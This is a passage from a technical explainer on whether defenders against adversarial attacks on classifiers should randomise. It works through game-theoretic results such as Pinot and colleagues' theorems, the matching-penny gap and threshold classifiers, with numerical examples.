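An attacker can also know the true class without seeing the exact input. Someone who sticks a patterned label on a stop sign knows what the sign is, but not the exact image a passing car's camera will record. In *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021) call this attacker "noise-agnostic", because he doesn't know the random noise in the measurement, and compare him with a "noise-aware" attacker who also sees the exact data. Only the noise-aware attacker can tell whether an error is possible on a given occasion, so the noise-agnostic one has to maximise the probability of an error instead.

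For two classes with bell-shaped noise, Puranik and colleagues prove that the best attack against their proposed defence is the same whether or not the attacker sees the noise. He pushes every measurement as far as the limit allows towards the other class. Seeing the noise therefore causes no extra errors. If attacks cost money, which they don't in this model, seeing the noise would help the attacker, as it does in the payoff model. He could save his money whenever the noise had made success impossible or the defender was going to be wrong anyway. With more than two classes, the best direction to push may depend on the noise, and Puranik and colleagues need separate methods to find the best attack with and without seeing it.

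Tondi and colleagues find a case in which knowledge of the defence is also useless to the attacker. When the defender sees a long sequence of data and considers only how often each symbol occurs, the same attack is best whatever rule she uses, and the attacker can carry it out without knowing the statistics of the two sources.

### When knowing the truth is no help

The same distinction comes up in networks where sensors report to a central computer and an attacker controls some of them. Researchers call the attacker's sensors "Byzantine". *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes research on Byzantine sensors with and without access to the true state of the world. A common measure of their power is the share of sensors the attacker must control to make the computer's decision no better than a coin toss.

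Knowing the truth reduces the share of sensors an attacker needs. Suppose there are two possible states and each honest sensor is right 80% of the time. Byzantine sensors that know the truth can lie every time, so the reports become useless once the attacker controls 37.5% of the sensors, because $0.625\times0.8=0.5$. If each Byzantine sensor has only its own reading, it can do no better than report the opposite, which is false only 80% of the time. The attacker then needs half the sensors. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) derives the same minimum.

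*Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, July 2026) reached the opposite conclusion on a similar problem. A collector pays several computers to calculate the same number and can't check the answer. Honest computers report the true value with a small random error. An adversary who knows the exact true value controls the others, possibly a majority, and wants her to accept a bad estimate. If the reports are too far apart, she rejects them all. Otherwise she takes the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali prove that the adversary gains nothing by adapting his lies to the true value. For any strategy that does so, there is another that ignores the true value and has exactly the same chance of acceptance and the same average squared error.

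The case of two computers shows why. Let the true value be $u$, the honest computer's error $h$ and the adversary's chosen error $z$. The reports are $u+h$ and $u+z$, so the distance between them is $|h-z|$ and their midpoint is off by $(h+z)/2$. Neither quantity depends on $u$, so knowing $u$ can't help the adversary choose $z$.

This depends on the adversary not seeing $h$. Suppose the honest error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the collector accepts reports that are at most 2 apart. If the adversary can't see $h$ and wants to be sure of acceptance, he can go no further than $z=1$ or $z=-1$, which gives an average squared error of 1/3. If he could see $h$, he could always place his report exactly 2 away from the honest one, on the side that makes the estimate worse. The collector would still accept every time, and the average squared error would be 7/3, seven times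 as large. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali rule this out by assuming that the adversary can't observe the honest errors.

The collector's rule also has to treat all true values alike. If she knew that the answer was below 100 and rejected any higher report, the adversary would benefit from knowing that the true value was 99. A classifier doesn't meet this condition, because whether its answer is wrong depends on the true label. In the coding game, the adversary needs to see the honest error, which is hidden from him much as the draw is hidden from someone who attacks a mixture.

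### When the defender doesn't know the attacker

The defender may lack information too. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) models a defender who doesn't know whether she is facing an attacker. With some fixed probability, the sender is an ordinary user, whose data always come from the same source. Otherwise he is an attacker, who picks a source from a given set but has no control over the individual data points. Each source carries a different deduction from his payoff. The paper shows that the defender's errors become exponentially rarer as she sees more data. Under its conditions, which include a single source with the smallest deduction that differs enough from ordinary use, the errors fall at the same rate as if every attacker used that source. This makes sense, because when almost any attack will fail, an attacker has little reason to accept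 a larger deduction for a better one.

She may also not know what an attacker wants. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali mention earlier work on the coding game in which the collector doesn't know the adversary's payoffs and learns from repeated rounds how strict to be. ICMAT's *Hypothesis Testing in Presence of Adversaries* presents adversarial risk analysis, which treats the whole problem from the defender's point of view, as an alternative to standard game theory.

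Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, give the defender a list of possible attacker types and the probability of each. A type is defined by what the attacker gains from each input if it gets through and what he loses if the defender detects it. If the defender detects input $v$ with probability $\pi(v)$, an attacker of type $i$ who submits it earns on average

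$$U_i^u(v)-\pi(v)\left[U_i^u(v)+U_i^d(v)\right]$$

where $U_i^u(v)$ is his gain if the attack goes undetected and $U_i^d(v)$ is his loss if it doesn't. When the gain is $1-\lambda$ and the loss is $\lambda$ for every input, this reduces to $p(v)-\lambda$, the payoff from the simpler model, with $p(v)=1-\pi(v)$.

In that simpler model, uncertainty about the type would hardly matter, because spreading a given number of errors evenly is the best defence whatever the attacker's $\lambda$. In Roussillon and Loiseau's model, the defender needs to consider the types because they may want different things. One credit-card thief may try a single large purchase and another many small ones, and extra checks on large purchases would stop only the first. Checking everything more strictly would stop both, but it would also cause more false alarms, and each has a cost.

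Roussillon and Loiseau assume that both sides know all the payoffs and the probability of each attacker type, but only the attacker knows his own type. They find that equilibria exist only in mixed strategies. The defender's equilibrium strategy also gives her the best result she can guarantee, so it remains a good choice even if the attacker learns her detection probabilities in advance, as long as he doesn't see the random draw. She can produce any set of detection probabilities by drawing a single threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and flagging every input $v$ whose detection probability $\pi(v)$ is at least that high.

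## The case for randomising

People who favour randomising argue that a defender can publish the odds she uses, as long as she hides the draw. An attacker can target the fixed errors of a deterministic classifier, but he can't target the result of a random draw that hasn't happened yet.

### Predicting against an adversary

The simplest version of the argument comes from online prediction, in which a program guesses a sequence of bits one at a time and is given the right answer after each guess. Suppose an adversary chooses the bits. If the program is deterministic, he can run a copy of it, see what it will guess next and choose the opposite, so the program is wrong every time (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2015). If it guesses at random with equal odds, it is wrong half the time on average, whatever he chooses.

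But a coin toss is a poor predictor when the sequence has a pattern. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, showed how to exploit patterns and still limit the damage from an adversary. Their program uses predictions from $n$ methods, now usually called experts, and needs no advance information about which is good. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. Each time an expert is wrong, the program multiplies that expert's weight by a fixed number $\beta$ below 1.

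The deterministic version guesses whichever bit has more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total shrinks to at most $(1+\beta)/2$ of what it was. The total can't fall below the weight of the best expert, which is $\beta^m$ if that expert has made $m$ mistakes. The number of mistakes $M$ that the program makes is therefore limited:

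$$M \le \frac{\ln n + m\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\left(2/(1+\beta)\right)}$$

With $\beta=\tfrac12$ this is about $2.41\,(m+\log_2 n)$. Even with $\beta$ very close to 1, the program may make about twice as many mistakes as the best expert in the long run.

The randomised version picks one expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copies its guess. If a share $F$ of the weight is on the wrong side, the program errs with probability $F$ and the total weight shrinks by the fraction $(1-\beta)F$. The same comparison with the best expert now gives

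$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \frac{\ln n + m\ln(1/\beta)}{1-\beta}$$

As $\beta$ approaches 1, the factor multiplying $m$ approaches 1 instead of 2, so the designer can bring the long-run error rate as close as they like to the best expert's. According to lecture notes from Princeton University, the saving arises when slightly more than half the weight is on experts who are wrong, because the deterministic program is then certain to err, while the randomised one errs only about half the time.

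Suppose the pool has two experts, one that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1, and $\beta=0.85$. Over 100 rounds, an adversary can make the deterministic program wrong every time, although the better expert is wrong at most 50 times. The randomised program's expected number of mistakes is at most about 59. If the sequence is nearly constant and the better expert is wrong only 5 times, the deterministic program makes at most about 19 mistakes, and the randomised one at most about 10 in expectation. *How to Use Expert Advice* (1995) shows that the smallest achievable excess over the best expert's mistakes is of the order of the square root of their number.

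The adversary in these results decides what the right answer is, which a spammer or malware author cannot do. A real attacker has to find an input that the classifier gets wrong without changing its true label. A deterministic classifier may have few such inputs within his reach, in which case predicting its answers helps him little. Applying the argument to classifiers therefore requires a model of what an attacker can do to an input.

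### Why free attacks can end in stalemate

Pinot and colleagues provide such a model, in which the attacker may move each input by at most $\varepsilon$. They begin with an attacker who faces no penalty for moving inputs, and show that there can then be an equilibrium without any randomising.

Suppose every input is a number and two equally common classes, A and B, follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. (These figures are illustrative, but Pinot and colleagues use a similar picture.) The best classifier labels everything below 0 as A and everything above 0 as B, and is wrong on 15.9% of inputs. An attacker with $\varepsilon=0.5$ can push every A half a unit to the right and every B half a unit to the left, raising the error rate to 30.9%.

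The defender can't improve on her boundary, because the curves now centre on −0.5 and 0.5, and 0 is still the best place to divide them. The attacker can't do any better either, so the two strategies form a pure equilibrium.

Most of the attacker's moves achieve nothing directly. An A at −2 moves to −1.5, where the classifier still labels it correctly, and an A at 0.3 was already on the wrong side. But the moves from further out fill the space the successful attacks leave behind. If he moved only the As between −0.5 and 0, that strip would contain no As, and the defender would want to relabel it. Pinot and colleagues regard the equilibrium as pathological because it depends on an attacker who doesn't mind making pointless changes. To attack a self-driving car this way, he would have to alter every image its camera might receive on any trip.

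### When every change costs something

They therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's score:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of errors} - \lambda \times \text{share of inputs moved}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. They call this the mass penalty, and suggest that it could represent a limit on queries or the risk of detection. In the earlier payoff model the attacker paid $\lambda$ for every submission. Here he pays only for the inputs he alters, and an error that the classifier would have made anyway is worth a full 1 to him.

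Against a deterministic classifier, the penalty turns him into the discriminating attacker described earlier, who changes only correctly classified inputs close to the boundary. Pinot and colleagues prove this, in their Lemma 1, by comparing the options for each input:

- If the classifier is already wrong, leaving the input alone scores 1 and moving it scores at most $1-\lambda$.
- If the classifier is right and the boundary is out of reach, leaving the input alone scores 0 and moving it scores $-\lambda$.
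- If the classifier is right and the boundary is within reach, moving the input across scores $1-\lambda$, which is more than 0.

In the bell-curve example with $\lambda=0.3$, the attacker moves the As between −0.5 and 0 and the Bs between 0 and 0.5, which make up 15.0% of all inputs. His score is $0.159+0.150\times0.7$, or about 0.264.

The defender's best reply to a known attack is to give each region the label that is more common there after the attack. The strip from −0.5 to 0, which she labels A, no longer contains any As but still contains the Bs that were there from the start, so she should label it B. The same reasoning applies on the other side of the boundary. But once she changes the labels, the attacker has a new boundary to aim at.

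Theorem 1 generalises this chase. Any best attack on a deterministic classifier moves all the correctly labelled inputs out of a strip beside the boundary, so the classifier is no longer the best reply to that attack. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, however small the penalty. Pinot and colleagues prove the same for a penalty that depends on how far the attacker moves each input. They conclude that adversarial training can't produce a perfect defence, because a classifier that learns to resist one optimal attack is always vulnerable to a different one.

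The proof assumes that both classes occur everywhere, even if only rarely. Without this assumption, the emptied strip might contain nothing from the other class, and the defender would have no reason to relabel it. If the classes lay more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a boundary midway between them would make no errors, and no attack on it could succeed. The game would then have a pure equilibrium even with a penalty.

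The theorem also leaves a gap in the argument for randomising. It rules out a stable pair of deterministic strategies, but a defender may not need stability. She can choose the classifier with the lowest error under the best attack on it, even though it isn't the best reply to that attack. To show that she should randomise, Pinot and colleagues have to find a mixture with a lower error under the best attack on that mixture.

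### A mixture that beats its original classifier

Theorem 2 constructs a randomised classifier from any deterministic one. The defender finds the best attack on the original classifier and builds a second classifier that is a best reply to that attack. For each input, the defender uses the original classifier with probability $\alpha$ and the second one otherwise. If $\alpha$ is less than 1 but greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the attacker's best score against the mixture is strictly lower than his best score against the original classifier. The theorem assumes that the attacker knows $\alpha$ but not which classifier is drawn.

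For the proof, Pinot and colleagues use a second classifier that changes the label of the emptied strip on one side only. In the bell-curve example, this moves the boundary from 0 to −0.5. Call the result the shifted classifier, and let $\lambda=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.8$. The attacker's best score on each kind of input is then as follows:

| True class and position | Original classifier alone | Mixture | Best action against the mixture |
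|---|---|---|---|
| A, below −1 | 0 | 0 | Leave alone |
| A, −1 to −0.5 | 0 | 0 | Leave alone |
| A, −0.5 to 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Move above 0, where both classifiers are wrong |
| A, above 0 | 1 | 1 | Leave alone |
| B, below −0.5 | 1 | 1 | Leave alone |
| B, −0.5 to 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Leave alone |
| B, 0 to 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Move below 0, where only the original is wrong |
| B, above 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Leave alone |

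Adding the shifted classifier creates new weaknesses, but they aren't worth attacking. An A between −1 and −0.5 was safe before, and the attacker could now move it to where the shifted classifier is wrong. He would gain 0.2 on average, but the move would take 0.3 off his payoff. The Bs just above 0 have become less profitable. He can still fool the original classifier on them, but the defender uses it only 80% of the time, so he nets 0.5 instead of 0.7. Some existing errors are also worth less to him, because the shifted classifier gets the Bs between −0.5 and 0 right.

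Overall, his score falls from 0.264 to 0.239. The error rate under attack falls from 30.9% to 28.4%, while the natural error rises from 15.9% to 16.4%.

The two lower limits on $\alpha$ prevent different losses. If $\lambda$ were 0.3 and $\alpha$ were 0.6, an attacker who fooled only the shifted classifier would gain 0.4 at a cost of 0.3, and the As between −1 and −0.5 would become targets, so $\alpha$ must exceed $1-\lambda$. The other limit matters when $\lambda$ is high. At $\lambda=0.9$, an attacker nets only 0.1 by moving an A out of the strip between −0.5 and 0. If the defender used the shifted classifier 20% of the time, the attacker would get 0.2 by leaving the same input alone.

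The limits also restrict how much the recipe can achieve, because the second classifier's weight has to be smaller than $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the defender can use the second classifier less than 1% of the time, and the attacker's score on any one input falls by less than 0.01. The improvement that Theorem 2 guarantees may therefore be too small to be useful.

Pinot and colleagues also compare a mixture with adversarial training, using a drawing of scattered points. Attacks succeed on eight points against the ordinary classifier. Adversarial training bends the boundary around some of the points, which prevents five attacks but makes four new ones possible, leaving seven. The mixture chooses by coin toss between the ordinary classifier and one that resists the attack. This halves the success rate of six of the original attacks and adds three new ones that work half the time, for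 an expected total of 6.5 successful attacks. Pinot and colleagues built mixtures of trained image classifiers on the same principle and reported gains, though other researchers later found the training method inadequate.

Randomising helps because the defender picks one classifier at random for each decision instead of letting them all vote. An attacker who can fool the majority always succeeds against a vote, because the minority is overruled. With random picking, each classifier still makes its share of the decisions, so the attacker fails whenever the defender picks one that isn't fooled.

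### When the attacker randomises too

In Theorem 2 only the defender randomises. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides do so, and explain why with an example that has only three possible inputs:

| Input | True label | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Positive | 1/4 |
| 0 | Negative | 1/2 |
| 1 | Positive | 1/4 |

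The attacker can move any input by up to 1 without penalty. The defender has two classifiers. The left classifier labels inputs below −½ as positive, and the right classifier labels inputs above ½ as positive. Without an attack, each misses one of the two positive inputs and has a natural error of 1/4.

Under attack, both classifiers get every input wrong, so each has an adversarial risk of 1. Against the left classifier, the attacker moves the input at 0 to −1, which makes it look positive, and the input at −1 to 0, which makes it look negative. The classifier already gets the input at 1 wrong. The right classifier fails in the same way with the directions reversed.

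A coin toss between them reduces the risk to 3/4. The attacker can still move either positive input to 0, where both classifiers call it negative. But he has to choose a direction for the input at 0. Moving it to −1 fools only the left classifier and moving it to 1 fools only the right one, so he succeeds half the time:

$$\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac34$$

If the attacker always moved the input at 0 to the right, and the defender knew this, she could use the left classifier every time and reduce the risk to 1/2. He can prevent that by tossing his own coin to choose the direction. The risk is then 3/4 whichever classifier she uses. The two coin tosses form a mixed equilibrium, at least as long as she has only these two classifiers to choose from.

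Meunier and colleagues prove a general version. Let the defender choose any probability distribution over a set of classifiers, and let the attacker move each input at random within the limit $\varepsilon$. Under mild conditions on how the game measures errors, the lowest risk that the defender can guarantee equals the highest risk that the attacker can guarantee:

$$\inf_{\text{mixtures}}\ \max_{\text{attacks}}\ \text{risk} \;=\; \max_{\text{attacks}}\ \inf_{\text{mixtures}}\ \text{risk}$$

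The defender commits first on the left side of the equation, and the attacker commits first on the right. Since the two sides are equal, neither player loses by announcing its probabilities. The attacker always has an optimal attack, but the defender may not have an optimal mixture, so the theorem guarantees approximate equilibria. For any margin, however small, the defender has a mixture whose risk is within that margin of the best possible value.

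The attacker can lose a lot by going first without randomising, as the three-point example shows. If he goes second, he doesn't need to randomise, because he can choose the most damaging move for each input against any given mixture. This is consistent with Pinot and colleagues' conclusion from their Theorem 1 that, when both sides are deterministic in their penalised game, an attack that has to work against an unknown classifier is always weaker than one designed for a particular classifier.

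The equilibrium theorem holds without a penalty, which makes it more general than the results of Pinot and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence for randomising. It implies that mixtures are at least as good as single classifiers from the same set, but not that they are strictly better, and in Pydi and Jog's version of the game a pure equilibrium already exists.

### The matching-penny gap

Whether a mixture is strictly better depends on whether its members fail under the same alterations. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as an exact formula. It assumes an attacker who faces no penalty for attacking and knows everything except which classifier will be drawn. The formula covers any defence that draws from a set of deterministic classifiers, including defences that add random noise to the input or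 to a neural network's weights.

For an input $x$ with true label $y$, they define two quantities. $V(x,y)$ is the probability that the mixture draws a classifier that the attacker could fool on this input, if he knew which one he faced. $S(x,y)$ is the highest probability of success that he can achieve with a single alteration. The matching-penny gap is the difference:

$$\pi(x,y)=V(x,y)-S(x,y)$$

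The name refers to the game of matching pennies. In the three-point example, both classifiers are vulnerable at 0, so $V=1$. Any single move fools only one of them, so $S=\tfrac12$ and the gap is $\tfrac12$. At −1 and 1 the gap is zero, because one move fools both.

Theorem 3.2 states that the risk of a mixture is the average risk of its members minus the average gap:

$$R_\varepsilon(\text{mixture})=\mathbb{E}[R_\varepsilon(\text{member})]-\mathbb{E}[\pi(x,y)]$$

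Averaging $V$ over all inputs gives the members' average risk, because a member's risk is the share of inputs on which the attacker could fool it. Averaging $S$ gives the mixture's risk, because $S$ is what the attacker achieves when he must commit to one alteration. In the three-point example, the members' average risk is 1 and the average gap is 1/4, so the mixture's risk is again 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

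So a mixture never does worse than the average of its members, but the defender could always use the best member alone. The mixture beats that member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. If all the members have the same risk, any positive gap is enough.

Suppose two classifiers have adversarial risks of 30% and 40%. Let $g$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either one, but not both with the same alteration. An equal mixture has an average gap of $g/2$, so its risk is $35\%-g/2$. If $g$ is 20%, the mixture's risk is 25%, which beats both members. If $g$ is 8%, its risk is 31%, and the defender should use the better classifier. Changing the odds doesn't rescue the mixture. With a weight $p$ of at least ½ on the better classifier, the risk is

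$$30\% + (1-p)(10\%-g)$$

If $g$ is above 10%, equal odds are best, and if it is below 10%, the best choice is not to randomise at all.

Randomising can reduce the risk by anywhere from 0 to 1. At the upper extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues consider a single input and a family of linear classifiers whose boundaries all lie exactly $\varepsilon$ away, each in a different direction. The attacker can fool any one of them by moving the input straight towards its boundary, so each has a risk of 1. But no move fools two at once, and if the defender draws a direction uniformly at random, the attacker has zero chance of guessing it, so the mixture has a risk of 0.

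Classifiers with parallel boundaries, such as the original and shifted classifiers in the bell-curve example, are the other extreme. When two of them are vulnerable on the same input, the attacker can fool both by pushing the input past the further boundary, so the gap is always zero. Without a penalty for attacking, their mixture is wrong on 31.3% of inputs under attack, slightly more than the original classifier's 30.9%. The improvement in the earlier table therefore came entirely from the penalty, which made some attacks not worthwhile, and not from any difficulty in fooling both classifiers at once.

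Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give another example between these extremes. In their example, which has four possible inputs, no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4. However, they also prove that for any mixture on a problem with two labels, some deterministic classifier does at least as well, though it may be more complicated than the classifiers in the mixture.

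### Equal odds or none

The all-or-nothing pattern in the two-classifier calculation also appears in earlier work that models the attacker differently. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, start with an attacker who tries to copy the defender's classifier by observing its outputs. They prove that if the defender can learn a classifier efficiently from data, the attacker can efficiently learn to imitate it as closely as he likes.

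Randomising between classifiers limits how accurately an attacker can copy the defender. Suppose the defender uses one classifier with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$, and the two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs. The attacker's best copy is whichever classifier the defender uses more often, and it differs from the defender's answers at a rate of $\Delta\min(p,1-p)$. In experiments with a collection of company emails, Vorobeychik and Li trained two spam filters on separate halves of the features and switched between them at random. This made the filters much harder to copy when the defender had little training data. With more data, the two filters became more alike and the advantage faded.

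The defender's best policy depends on how the attacker uses his copy. In a targeted attack, he picks an input that one of the two classifiers gets wrong. If the defender draws that classifier, the attack succeeds. If she draws the other, it succeeds with probability $1-\Delta$. Her best policy against this attack is to use each classifier half the time, even if one is much more accurate, which makes the attacker's success rate $1-\Delta/2$.

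Randomising helps only a little when the classifiers are good. Two classifiers with error rates of 5% can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, so randomising reduces the success rate of a targeted attack from 100% to 95% at best. Less accurate classifiers could disagree more often, which would protect the defender better. Vorobeychik and Li take this as a sign that a model of targeted attacks alone is too narrow, not as a reason to use bad classifiers.

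In what they call an indiscriminate attack, the attacker has to tamper with a broad class of inputs rather than a single chosen one. If the tampering is equally likely to affect inputs the classifier gets right and inputs it gets wrong, the defender should usually just use her more accurate classifier. But they find "a stronger push towards randomization" when the attacker takes account of whether the classifier is right. Of their results, this one is the most relevant to attackers who know when a classifier is wrong.

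To see the effect in their model, suppose that two classifiers each err on 10% of inputs, with no errors in common, and that every input the attacker tampers with becomes an error. He chooses one classifier to attack.

If the attacker tampers with half of all inputs, regardless of whether the classifier he is attacking is right, the error rate is 55% whatever the defender does. If he tampers only with half of the inputs that this classifier gets right, the error rate is still 55% when she always uses that classifier. It is 50% when she always uses the other one, which gets right some of the untouched inputs that the attacked classifier gets wrong. If she chooses between the two by tossing a coin, the error rate is 52.5%, whichever classifier he attacks.

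A difference in accuracy between the classifiers can easily remove the advantage of randomising. If one errs on 20% of inputs instead of 10%, the attacker can hold the error rate at 55% by attacking the better one, however the defender mixes them. Vorobeychik and Li likewise find that using only the more accurate classifier remains best over a wide range of conditions. In their model, the case for randomising is stronger when the attacker knows the correctness bit, but often not strong enough to outweigh a difference in accuracy.

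### Randomising over a whole family of classifiers

The defender can randomise over more than two classifiers. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, let her draw the weights of a linear classifier from a bell-shaped distribution, while the attacker draws his alterations from another. They point out that attackers already randomise, for example by adding random strings to malware or random dictionary words to spam. They also compare the idea to security games, which researchers use to plan random airport patrols with a limited number of police officers.

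The game between attacker and defender isn't zero-sum, because each side has its own costs. It has at least one equilibrium if each side's expected cost changes smoothly enough and has no separate local minima as that side adjusts its own distribution. Stronger conditions guarantee only one equilibrium, but the defender may not want to meet them. One way to do so is to penalise large alterations heavily, which makes the simulated attacker weaker and can leave the resulting classifier less robust.

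Rota Bulò and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files. They set each classifier to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs, then measured how many malicious ones it caught as the attacker made larger changes to them. On spam and PDF files, their classifier held up better than a standard one and better than one from a similar game without randomising. It caught slightly fewer malicious PDF files when the attacker made no changes.

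These results don't show that randomness was responsible. An older deterministic method, which prepares for the worst deletion or alteration of a few features, also held up well on spam and PDF files. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the gain on spam to a more even spread of weight across the features, which forces a spammer to change more words. Their simulated attacker also had perfect knowledge of the classifier he was attacking, so the tests didn't measure the benefit of hiding the random draw from an attacker. The researchers left open how much the robustness depends on using probability distributions.

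## The case for a better deterministic classifier

In the three-point example, a coin toss between two classifiers reduces the adversarial risk from 1 to 3/4. But the defender could do better with a classifier that labels everything negative. Half of all inputs are negative, and this classifier labels them correctly wherever the attacker moves them, so its risk is 1/2.

Critics of randomising argue that mixtures look good in such examples because randomness makes up for the bad classifiers in them. They argue that a defender with a richer set of classifiers to choose from would do at least as well without randomising. Meunier and colleagues note that when nobody attacks, randomising never lowers the best achievable error rate. With a deterministic classifier, the defender also has no random draw to keep secret.

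The critics are right about problems with two labels if attacking carries no penalty and the defender can use any classifier. With three or more labels, they are sometimes wrong.

### Turning a mixture into thresholds

Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the mixture labels $x$ positive rather than negative. An attacker who can't see which classifier is drawn needs to know only $h$, because his chance of success at $x$ depends only on $h(x)$.

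For each number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, define a threshold classifier $h^\alpha$ that labels $x$ positive if $h(x)>\alpha$ and negative otherwise. Each of these classifiers is deterministic. For a mixture of finitely many classifiers, Theorem 4.1 of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues states that

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha\;\ge\;\min_\alpha R_\varepsilon(h^\alpha)$$

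The mixture's adversarial risk is the average of the threshold classifiers' adversarial risks, so at least one threshold classifier has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

To prove it, take a single input whose true label is negative. Against the mixture, the attacker moves it to the point within reach where $h$ is highest. The value of $h$ there, $h_{\max}$, is his probability of success. Against a classifier with threshold $\alpha$, he succeeds if he can reach a point where $h$ exceeds $\alpha$, which he can whenever $\alpha$ is below $h_{\max}$. If $\alpha$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that happens with probability $h_{\max}$. So, averaged over all thresholds, the threshold classifiers fail on this input exactly as often as the mixture.

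If the true label is positive, the attacker looks for the point where $h$ takes its lowest value, $h_{\min}$. The mixture fails there with probability $1-h_{\min}$. A threshold classifier fails if $\alpha$ is at least $h_{\min}$, which is true for a share $1-h_{\min}$ of thresholds, so the share of thresholds that fail again equals the mixture's failure probability.

Since they agree on every input, they also agree on the average over all inputs, which gives the equality in the theorem. The inequality follows because the numbers in an average can't all be higher than the average.

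The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that a mixture beats the average of its members only if there is a matching-penny gap. A defender who draws $\alpha$ at random and uses $h^\alpha$ labels each input positive with the same probability as the original mixture, so the attacker faces the same defence. But the threshold classifiers are nested, because if one of them labels an input positive, those with lower thresholds do too. A single alteration therefore fools every threshold classifier that the attacker could fool on that input. He doesn't have to guess which one he faces, so the gap is zero and the defender does at least as well by always using the best one.

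### Working through the three-point example

The mixture in the three-point example chooses by coin toss between a classifier that labels inputs below −½ positive and one that labels inputs above ½ positive. So $h(x)$ is ½ at both ends of the line and 0 in the middle, and there are only two different threshold classifiers.

If $\alpha$ is below ½, the threshold classifier labels both ends positive. It gets all three inputs right when nobody interferes. But the attacker can push the negative input at 0 out to either end and pull both positive inputs in to 0, so its risk is 1. If $\alpha$ is ½ or more, no input qualifies as positive, and the result is the constant classifier with a risk of 1/2. Each covers half of the possible thresholds, so their average risk is

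$$\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac34$$

which is the mixture's risk.

No defence, randomised or not, can get its error below 1/2 here. The attacker can move the positive input at −1 and half of the negative inputs to −½, and move the positive input at 1 and the other half of the negative inputs to ½. Positive and negative inputs are then equally common at each point, so any answer is wrong half the time.

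The constant classifier does have a higher natural error than the mixture:

| Defence | Natural error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends positive | 0 | 1 |
| Everything negative | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coin toss | 1/4 | 3/4 |

No deterministic classifier can match the coin toss on both measures. To keep its natural error at 1/4 or less, it would have to classify the input at 0 and at least one of the positive inputs correctly. The attacker could then move the input at 0 to that positive input's place and both positive inputs to 0, and every answer would be wrong. A defender who has to keep both measures under fixed limits may therefore still need the mixture.

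The defender doesn't need the coin toss if she only wants to minimise errors and knows how often attackers are present. Suppose they attack a share $s$ of inputs. The classifier that labels both ends positive is wrong on a share $s$ of inputs, the constant classifier is wrong on half, and the coin toss is wrong on the average of the two. One of the deterministic classifiers is therefore always at least as good as the coin toss: the first if $s$ is below ½, and the constant one if $s$ is above ½.

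### Votes and smoothing

If a mixture picks among $n$ classifiers with equal probability, its threshold classifiers are votes. Each labels an input positive if at least $k$ of the $n$ members do, where $k$ runs from 1 to $n$. The defender has only $n$ of them to compare. (With unequal odds there can be up to $2^n$, each a weighted vote.)

The best voting rule is not always a majority vote. Suppose three classifiers vote, and the adversarial risk is 20% if one positive vote is enough for a positive label, 45% if two are needed and 40% if all three are needed. Picking one of the three classifiers at random gives a risk of 35%, the average of these figures. This is lower than the 45% risk of a majority vote, but higher than the 20% risk when one positive vote is enough. Advocates of randomising are therefore right that a majority vote can be a worse defence than a random pick, but with two labels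 some other voting rule will be at least as good as the random pick.

The theorem also covers defences that add random noise to the input before classifying it. Here $h(x)$ is the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ is classified as positive, and the threshold classifier labels $x$ positive if that probability exceeds $\alpha$. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ this is randomised smoothing, an established method that, despite its name, is deterministic if the defender can calculate the probability exactly. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that for every noise defence there is a smoothing classifier that is at least as robust, although its threshold may not be ½. In practice the defender has to estimate the probability by classifying many noisy copies, which takes more computing time and leaves a little randomness in the answers.

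The defender can avoid this leftover randomness by choosing the noise in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to build a deterministic classifier from a randomised one by fixing $t$ random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices. If $t$ is at least of the order of the logarithm of the number of alterations available to the attacker, the new classifier's loss under attack is, with high probability, closely related to the original's. This guarantee is weaker than "no worse", but it doesn't take many seeds, since squaring the number of alterations only doubles the required $t$.

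Votes and smoothing both require more computation than the defences they replace. A vote runs every member of a mixture on each input, rather than just one.

### When mixing adds nothing

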